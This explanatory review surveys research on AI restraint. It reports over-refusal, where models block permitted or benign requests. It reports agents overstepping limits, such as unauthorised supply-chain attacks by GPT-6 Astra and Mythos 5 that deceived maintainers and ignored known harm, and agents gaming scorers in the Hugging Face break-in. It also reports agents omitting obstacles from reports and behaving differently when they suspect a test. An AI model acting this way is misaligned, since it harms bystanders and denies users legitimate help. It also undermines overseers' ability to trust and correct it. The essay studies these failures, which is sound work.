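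The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The unfiltered base model chose the bad action 45% of the time on questions that the invented documents covered. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding examples of good behaviour reduced it to 9%. Adding bad examples raised it to 51%. The good examples helped almost as much on questions that the documents did not cover, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%.

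Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' study, whereas training only on safe text made Maini and colleagues' model worse. But Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI and measured which of two actions a model picked, while Maini and colleagues removed harmful content and measured compliance with harmful requests. Picking the good action in a multiple-choice question is only a rough sign of restraint, because nobody is pressing the model and it doesn't have to write a reply.

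The effect persisted through later training. All four models went through the same post-training, which included refusals of dangerous requests. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching values before refusals, but it included no model that learned them in the reverse order, so it can't show that teaching values first is better.

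Tice and colleagues varied when the documents appeared. For some models, they added the documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of the process. For others, they added them in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The post-trained versions received no special instruction.

| Invented documents | Base model | After post-training |
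|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, last 1% only | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour, last 1% only | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Documents shown late in training changed the base models most, as one would expect if models are strongly influenced by what they read last. Post-training then undid more of what models had learned late. The rate of bad choices rose by 4 points in the model that had seen good examples throughout training, and by 14 to 18 points in the models that saw them late. The first model had also read roughly ten times as many of these documents, so its smaller rise may not be due to early teaching.

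The comparison between the two late groups is fairer, because both were trained on the same 500 million tokens of invented text. For good behaviour, the later group ended with fewer bad choices (15.2% against 24.2%), and did so again when the researchers repeated the comparison on filtered text (11.9% against 20.4%). This doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the invented documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining but half of it in the final stage. That difference in concentration may explain the result.

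Surprisingly, a model that read the bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after post-training than one that never read them (26.9% against 34.9%), while adding them late led to more bad choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, earlier learning would affect what later training achieves, but the model that read the examples throughout pretraining again read about ten times as much. Each version also comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

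The researchers also tried to teach character through fiction. They rewrote public-domain novels, such as Huckleberry Finn, to give the hero a loyal AI companion, and generated stories about an unnamed virtuous being who followed a list of written principles. Both sets of stories worked less well than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions. This isn't strong evidence against teaching character, because stories contain a lot of plot and scenery, and the other documents resembled the test questions much more closely. But it does suggest that a small model doesn't easily generalize from a kind character in a story to the right decision in a different situation.

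### Critical periods in neural networks

The strongest evidence that early training can do permanent damage comes from networks that classify images. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) takes its idea from animals and people. A child with an untreated cataract may never see well through that eye, even after surgery, because the visual system needs clear images during an early critical period.

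The researchers trained networks to recognise objects in small pictures and blurred the pictures for the first part of training. They then gave each network another 160 passes through the clear pictures, as many as a normal network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its error rate could be three times the normal one. In another experiment, they blurred the pictures for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around pass 30 and little or none when it began late.

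To find out why, the researchers measured Fisher information, which is how much a network's output changes when its connections change slightly. It rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving. The network was most sensitive to blur when Fisher information was high. The network normally relied heavily on its middle layers, but blur made it rely more on the last layer. It could reorganise itself only if the blur ended early.

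Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that noise teaches a network nothing about pictures, while blur teaches it, wrongly, that pictures have no fine detail. By analogy, misleading moral lessons early in training might be worse than none. But the model trained on bad examples of AI behaviour throughout pretraining ended up better than the one that never saw them, which suggests the opposite.

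A more important reason to doubt that these findings apply to restraint is that the permanent damage came from losing fine visual detail, which the early layers of a network learn to detect. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered quickly once the researchers corrected the problem. Deciding whether to help someone secretly stop their medication is much more like labeling a picture than detecting an edge. If language models work similarly, later training may be able to repair an early gap in moral training, though perhaps not one in the basic grasp of language.

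### Would early moral lessons change what later text teaches?

Supporters of early moral training argue that early lessons last longer and, more ambitiously, that they could change what a model learns from later text. A model that already has the concept of betrayal can learn from a novel about a false friend how betrayal looks, how people excuse it and what it does to the victim, while a model without the concept reads only a series of events. Since so much human writing deals with harm, trust and deception, a small amount of early teaching could affect what the model learns from billions of later pages. The model could then move on to cases where values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and finally develop a stable character of its own. By that stage, its restraint would be so closely tied to its other abilities that nobody could remove it without damaging them.

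The experiments support parts of this argument. Early training can have permanent effects, at least on how image networks process detail, and safety data in pretraining can make restraint survive harmless fine-tuning. But none of the experiments tested the argument's central step, that learning moral concepts early changes what a model later learns from ordinary text. Sam and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that the concepts should come first, because under ordinary generation their models often did better after first training on general text for a while.

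A direct test would train two models on the same short course on harm and deception and the same large collection of novels, with the course before the novels for one model and after them for the other. Researchers could then test both models with questions about betrayals that appear in the novels but not in the course. If the model trained on the course first answered better, and still did so after both models had the same post-training, the early concepts would have changed what it learned from the novels. A third model, trained on the course halfway through the novels, would help show whether the benefit came from learning the concepts early or just from training on some general text first.

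The last step, about restraint that nobody can remove without damaging the model, needs a different test. Maini and colleagues showed that their model kept most of its restraint while learning maths, but not that removing the restraint would have made the model worse at anything else. Someone could deliberately train the restraint out of a safety-pretrained model and an ordinary one, and compare how much general ability each lost. If both lost equally little, the early safety training would have made restraint more durable without making the model's other abilities depend on it.

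## Is a model's refusal a reflex or a judgement?

A model may refuse a request because a surface cue, such as a violent word, triggers a refusal whether or not anyone could get hurt, or because it has judged the request harmful. A refusal based on judgement should change with the likely harm, but not with the wording alone. Asking how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom is an easy test, because the question contains a violent word but poses no danger.

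Most refusals are harder to classify because dangerous requests usually sound dangerous too. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity, asked models to predict their own refusals, and studied cases where refusing was wrong.

### One direction or several

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The numbers work like coordinates, so a consistent pattern of change in them is a direction, like north-east on a map. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls refusal. Strengthening it made models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse harmful requests less often.

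This suggests that the final step in refusal is simple, like a switch, but that is weak evidence about the steps before it. A jury's verdict is also simple, either guilty or not guilty, and it doesn't show how carefully the jury weighed the evidence.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 groups of prompts. They studied three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some prompts were unsafe or inappropriate, while others asked for something the model couldn't do, left out essential information or treated the model as human. One group contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

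However, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style. One direction made a model stress that it wasn't human, while others produced moral objections or terse expressions of confusion. When Joad and colleagues broke the models' activity down into smaller features, they found a core set that many types of refusal shared, and others specific to a style or subject.

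The models therefore use much of the same machinery to decline a dangerous request and to decline one they can't carry out, although only the first could be restraint. This suggests that the shared core represents declining in general. The researchers looked only at the point just before the reply, so they could have missed an earlier assessment of harm.

### Recognising harm and refusing anyway, or not

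Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs in three small models of an assessment that comes before the refusal. They measured the models' internal activity at the end of the user's message and just before the reply, after the formatting markers that the software adds. At the end of the message, activity was similar across harmful requests, including those the model went on to answer. Just before the reply, it was similar across the requests that the model was about to refuse, including harmless ones.

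The requests that the models handled wrongly are the most informative. The table shows how often these requests could still be classified correctly from the models' activity at the end of the message.

| Model | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

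Most of the mistaken refusals look like reflexes, because the requests had registered as harmless in the models' internal activity. Of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered, over 40% had also registered as harmless, so the models seem to have missed the danger. The rest had registered as harmful, and the models answered anyway. These are the same two faults as in the medication example, but measured inside the model instead of inferred from its text. The percentages depend on where Zhao and colleagues drew the line between harmful and harmless, which they acknowledge may not be the best place.

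The researchers also tested whether the harm signal and the refusal signal do different things. They asked a model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal made the model begin to answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, but when they strengthened the refusal signal, it kept answering "No". They conclude that the refusal signal doesn't change the model's assessment. The signals clearly differ, but strengthening the refusal signal would make "No" more likely anyway, which could have hidden a change in the assessment.

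Refusal depends partly on the harm signal. Strengthening that signal made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, though the effect on the other two models was much weaker. Refusal also depended on format, as Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful requests in its usual format but only 58.9% of the same requests in a different one. That difference is hard to explain as a judgement about harm.

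In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of harmful compliance. The models began to answer harmful requests, but the harm signal barely changed. If this holds for other kinds of fine-tuning, a model that loses its restraint in later training may still detect harmful requests as well as before but no longer refuse them.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

If a model assesses harm before it refuses, it might also be able to say beforehand whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how confident they were, then sent the same request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

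| Model | Correct predictions | Calibration error | Correct when the model refused 20% to 40% of the wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 55.6% |

Llama's main error was predicting refusals that didn't happen. Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to do this, wrongly predicting refusal 60 times and compliance 3 times. GPT-5.2 was overconfident and gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. Its accuracy falls to 56.8% if partial refusals don't count as refusals.

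Weapons can't have been the hardest topic for all four models, although Gondil reports that they were. Accuracy on weapons ranged from 85.6% to 91.9%, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%). Gondil suggests that weapons are difficult because dangerous questions about them overlap with legitimate ones about history or chemistry.

The high overall scores don't require much self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and reports that models refused 0.3% of those at the middle level and 57% at the next level up. If they answered everything below the middle and refused everything at the top, an outsider who predicted refusals only for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. The last column of the table is a harder test. Each request had three wordings, and this column mostly covers requests that a model refused in one wording and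 answered in the other two. Someone who always predicted an answer would be right about 67% of the time on these, and only the Claude models did better.

Those requests also help show whether refusal is a reflex or a judgement, since a paraphrase should leave the harm unchanged. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied across the wordings for 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. Some of this could be random variation between replies, but the rest suggests sensitivity to wording.

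Even perfect predictions of a model's refusals wouldn't show whether the refusals are reflexes or judgements. People can predict reflexes too, such as their leg kicking when they are tapped below the knee.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

A model can also understand a request correctly and refuse for a poor reason. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help getting round a rule. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 1,290 of them, involving 19 kinds of authority, such as governments, landlords, schools and religious groups. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist facing censorship under an authoritarian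 government. Automated checks removed cases in which the injustice was debatable or the user's method gave the model a separate reason to refuse.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, without a system prompt, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the replies. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade a bad rule and 4.2% of requests to evade a fair one. The researchers counted the other 75.4% of replies about bad rules as refusals, but many were deflections, which offered sympathy, general information or a legal route, such as filing a complaint, without helping the user evade the rule.

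The danger of answering explains part of the result. One check flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases because a useful answer would need knowledge that is risky in itself, such as knowledge of security systems. The models still refused 59.6% of the time in the remaining cases.

Some of those refusals may have been right. For one type of justified exception, the instructions for writing the cases give the example of a driver who speeds through a school zone because they are late for work. Cases with such weak justifications are probably rare in the final set, since human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 200.

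The models responded to the quality of the rule. They were about six times as likely to help when the rule was bad, which a simple reflex against rule-breaking can't explain. They also discussed the case against the rule in 57.5% of their replies about bad rules, compared with 4.5% for fair ones, and they did so in more than half of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognize the problem with a rule and refuse anyway. This probably happens less often than the figures suggest, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4, which graded the replies, was too quick to count them as discussing the case against the rule. When GPT-5.4 was itself tested, extra reasoning made no real difference. It helped with 9.7% of the bad-rule requests when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it didn't.

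### What refusals do to people in distress

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had encountered a refusal. One had told the chatbot that alcohol made him more tired now than when he was young. He hadn't asked for medical advice, but the chatbot replied that it couldn't give any and that he should speak to a doctor. The reply looks like a response to the words "alcohol" and "tired". He said it made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side.

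Other users described shame, anger or a sense of losing a friend. One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." But one user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help and later decided it had been right. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care.

Survey participants also rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, though ratings varied widely within each group. The examples came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so typical refusals might score higher. The sample was small and self-selected, and the ratings can't show how often refusals do harm.

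One user preferred even blunt refusals to a gentle change of subject, because the change of subject was harder to recognise as a refusal.

For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, researchers interviewed 21 adolescents who had injured themselves in the past month. They report that participants frequently described chatbots cutting conversations short, but on this point the paper quotes only the teenager mentioned earlier, whose therapy chatbots wouldn't discuss self-injury. The researchers criticise safety tests that treat self-injury as a sign of imminent suicide. Some teenagers said they hurt themselves to avoid something worse, including acting on suicidal thoughts. One had lied on every mental health questionnaire because the forms didn't distinguish self-injury from being suicidal. A chatbot that makes the same mistake may take away one of the few places where such a teenager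 is willing to talk.

The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study said that when a client mentions suicide, they ask about plans, intent, access to means and past attempts, and the answers determine how concerned they are. One said that if someone asked where to find methamphetamine, she would want to know what they hoped to get from it. A model that asked such questions and acted on the answers would be showing judgement, whether it helped or refused.

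### Scoring both errors together

A model can reach a failure rate of zero by refusing everything, but refusing without regard to danger isn't restraint. Real models seem to do this to a lesser degree. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, which found that models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in exactly the same order.

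The simplest remedy is to test equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and score the model on how many it handles correctly overall. Joad and colleagues did this with 200 prompts. When they strengthened certain directions until Gemma 2 refused everything, it scored 100% on the harmful prompts but 50% overall, no better than chance. On a test with nine harmful prompts for every harmless one, refusing everything would score 90%.

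A stricter test would pair each dangerous request with a harmless one in similar words and give a model a point only if it handled both correctly. A model that refused everything would score zero, as would one that answered everything.

Even with both error rates in hand, the choice of summary can change the verdict. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade bad rules and 33.5% of those to evade fair ones, a gap of 24.5 percentage points. Across all 18 configurations the gap was 20.3 points, so by this measure Grok-4 was slightly better than average at telling bad rules from fair ones. Pattison and colleagues call it merely more permissive, and a measure from signal detection theory, which Gondil also uses, supports them:

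d′ = z(rate of helping when it is right) − z(rate of helping when it is wrong)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Grok-4's rate of help rises from 34% to 58%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The pooled rate for all the configurations rises from 4% to 25%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and so indicates more discrimination on this measure.

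None of these scores reflects how much each error costs. For that, the expected cost per request is:

share harmful × rate of harmful answers × cost of each + share harmless × rate of needless refusals × cost of each

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. Then a model that answers 1% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones does about four times as much damage as one that answers 5% and refuses 2%. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad, the more cautious model is clearly better. A company could therefore reasonably accept more needless refusals on questions about biological weapons than in conversations about self-injury, where a needless refusal can itself do serious harm.

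### Why the internal structure doesn't reveal its history

The evidence that models judge requests is stronger than the evidence that those judgements determine their replies. The small models that Zhao and colleagues studied often refused requests they had registered as harmless, and larger models discussed why a rule was unjust but still refused to help. A separate signal for harm is therefore good evidence that models do more than match keywords, but not that this signal controls what they do.

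It also doesn't show how the model came to have it. On the objective view, pretraining on human text gives a model a concept of harm, and later rewards train it to refuse in response to that concept and, less helpfully, to words that often accompany it. On the developmental view, recognising harm comes first and holding back builds on that recognition, but the two aren't yet properly connected in current models. Both views predict separate signals for harm and refusal, with an unreliable link between them.

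Changing a model's training is more informative than inspecting the trained model. Joad and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Kim (2026) in which models trained on refusals with reasons, instead of stock phrases, refused fewer harmless requests and stayed as safe. This suggests that better training examples can make refusals more discriminating without training the model in developmental stages.

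To test for dependence, researchers could follow the harm signal through training, as Zhao and colleagues propose, and check whether it appears before reliable refusals. They could then weaken the signal in an early copy of the model and continue the same training. If that copy learned to refuse only in response to surface cues, judgement would depend on the earlier signal. If it learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones just as well without recovering the signal, the order in which the two normally appear would be incidental.

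## Do models hold back when they act rather than answer?

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Even if the user never asks for anything harmful, the task itself can create pressure to overstep, usually when every permitted way of finishing it has failed. Suppose an office worker tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the only large files left belong to another department. The request is harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse it. Restraint means leaving those files alone and reporting that the job isn't finished.

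According to OpenAI, its most capable models could cause severe harm by hacking if malicious people misused them or if a model took unauthorised action by itself. The tests on violence and terrorism covered only misuse.

Most of the evidence on unauthorised action comes from security tests, in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that these tests require hacking, but only within a defined scope and set of rules. A model therefore can't pass by refusing everything that sounds like hacking.

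### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would stay within such limits. AISI ran the test before Astra's public release, in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block unauthorised activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

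*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI asked the models only to do the security task. In 29.2% of runs, Astra nevertheless carried out a complete attack on an outside software project, using fake identities to deceive the simulated people who ran it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests.

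Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Constantin reports that Astra defended its attacks as harmless, not explicitly forbidden, or the only option left. The last argument explains why an attack would be useful but gives no reason to think it was allowed.

AISI then stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Choosing the worst scenarios may have exaggerated the drop, but even at Astra's overall rate, 49 runs would have produced about 14 attacks. The clearer wording therefore prevented many attacks, much as an explicit ban worked best in the die-roll experiment. In many of the original runs, Astra seems to have assumed that anything not mentioned was allowed,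 but that can't excuse the four attacks that happened under the clearer wording.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It could only get an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might well have said no, so the test may overstate how often Astra would attack if someone were there to answer. But people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervising them.

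### Does restraint grow with capability?

Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. On a later AISI test, which the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve, Astra succeeded in every run it finished and Sol in none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Yet Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol, the opposite of what we would expect if capability brought restraint.

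Part of that gap may reflect a difference in skill rather than restraint, because the 29.2% and 6.3% include only completed attacks. Sol might have started attacks that it couldn't finish. Comparing how often each model started an attack would be fairer.

A second AISI experiment gives another reason to doubt that the older models have much restraint. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed several models partway through an attack that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had begun. Both Sol and GPT-5.5 frequently continued it. Their rates in the first test may have been low because they seldom got as far as such an attack, rather than because they would have stopped.

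OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its two models. It reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI and AISI could both be right if Astra is more careful than Sol in ordinary work but less careful when it is stuck. Most coding tasks presumably have a permitted solution, while AISI's test began after earlier attempts had failed.

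Anthropic's models don't show a simple relationship between capability and restraint either. Mythos 5 gave biased justifications for its attacks more often than the company's less capable models, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model released in September 2026, produced no attacks in the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed. Capability doesn't guarantee restraint, though these comparisons can't show that it weakens restraint, because the models also differ in their training.

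### Attacking despite knowing the harm

The attack that AISI replayed was originally aimed at real people. In July 2026, UK AISI compared seven models with live internet access over 122 runs on two practice networks. After failing to break into a practice network, Mythos 5 turned to an unrelated software project and tried to trick its maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said the attempt did not succeed.

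AISI's instructions were partly to blame. They named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But they didn't say how agents could use the internet, according to OpenAI, whose Sol model also took two unauthorised actions. Anthropic says that in four earlier incidents, Claude was falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent with false information about who could get hurt may miss a danger it would otherwise have recognised.

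Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's test was harder to excuse because, in the terms used for the medication example, it noticed the danger and gave way. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, which it called "completely off the table". Later it wrote that the consequences of its attack were "genuine", but it carried on.

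Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work, and the researchers edited such a summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every sample after 16 edits.

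This comes close to a direct test of restraint as defined at the start, which requires a model's behaviour to depend on the danger. Adding evidence of danger changed the model's answers but not its actions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It seems to have followed a prohibition more readily than it acted on its own assessment of harm.

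Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between words and actions remained in three models, all from Anthropic. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

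Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about possible harm. Mythos 5 frequently produced arguments that the maintainer was simulated instead. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which concluded that the maintainer wasn't real. Honest mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever lets the task continue.

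They suggest that Anthropic's safety training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the details of the training needed to test this. If they are right, a safety test made up of questions could make a model look safer than it would be when used as an agent.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence about what can lead agents to exceed their limits. OpenAI had given agents a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. It also describes agents that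 joined after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

This fits the objective view well. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they couldn't get one honestly on an impossible task. If training rewards completed tasks and doesn't penalize a model for exceeding its authority, the model should learn to treat limits as obstacles. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* showed this in a controlled experiment, where training on the task reward alone made a model break far more rules.

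The agents' behaviour is harder to explain as a direct response to a score. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the answers would have passed and the agents were trying to meet a requirement they had only assumed. Past rewards could have taught them a general habit of working out what a scorer checks for, but that is an inference about their training. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd if they were pursuing only their own scores.

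A supporter of the developmental view could also accept METR's finding, because someone who thinks only about how an examiner will mark their work has learned to satisfy examiners without taking in the reasons for the rules. So the finding suggests what the agents were pursuing, but doesn't show whether better rewards would be enough to fix the problem. METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning. To analyse these, it relied heavily on AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

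Tracing the behaviour back through training would be stronger evidence. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed investigating whether such misbehaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. If developers removed those runs and the behaviour disappeared, the objective view would be much better supported.

### Training against covert actions

Developers have tried to train this kind of misbehaviour away. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

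Those large drops show that training on principles can carry over to new situations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Test results could be misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 30% of tests, it will misbehave in 7% of all tests. If training only makes it better at recognising tests, raising that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5% even though its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

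Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did well partly because it recognized it might be in a test. Its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, and models that wrote this generally didn't attack. This resembles situational compliance in children, who keep a rule while a parent is there to enforce it.

Awareness of being in a simulation can have the opposite effect, because a model that concludes its targets are simulated has an excuse to attack, as Mythos 5 did. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its Astra test. It could have raised or lowered the 29.2% figure, since Astra may have attacked because it thought nobody was real, or held back because it suspected that someone was checking. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They still recommend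 treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation in real use.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI therefore appears to have treated overstepping as a reason to hold back a model, separately from the risk of misuse. The news came on the same day as AISI's results for the earlier Astra.

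OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. He thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone, because knowing it is being tested can also give a model an excuse to misbehave.

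The safety report also says that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Such omissions make restraint harder to supervise, because an agent that stops at the limit of its authority has to tell someone what it couldn't do.
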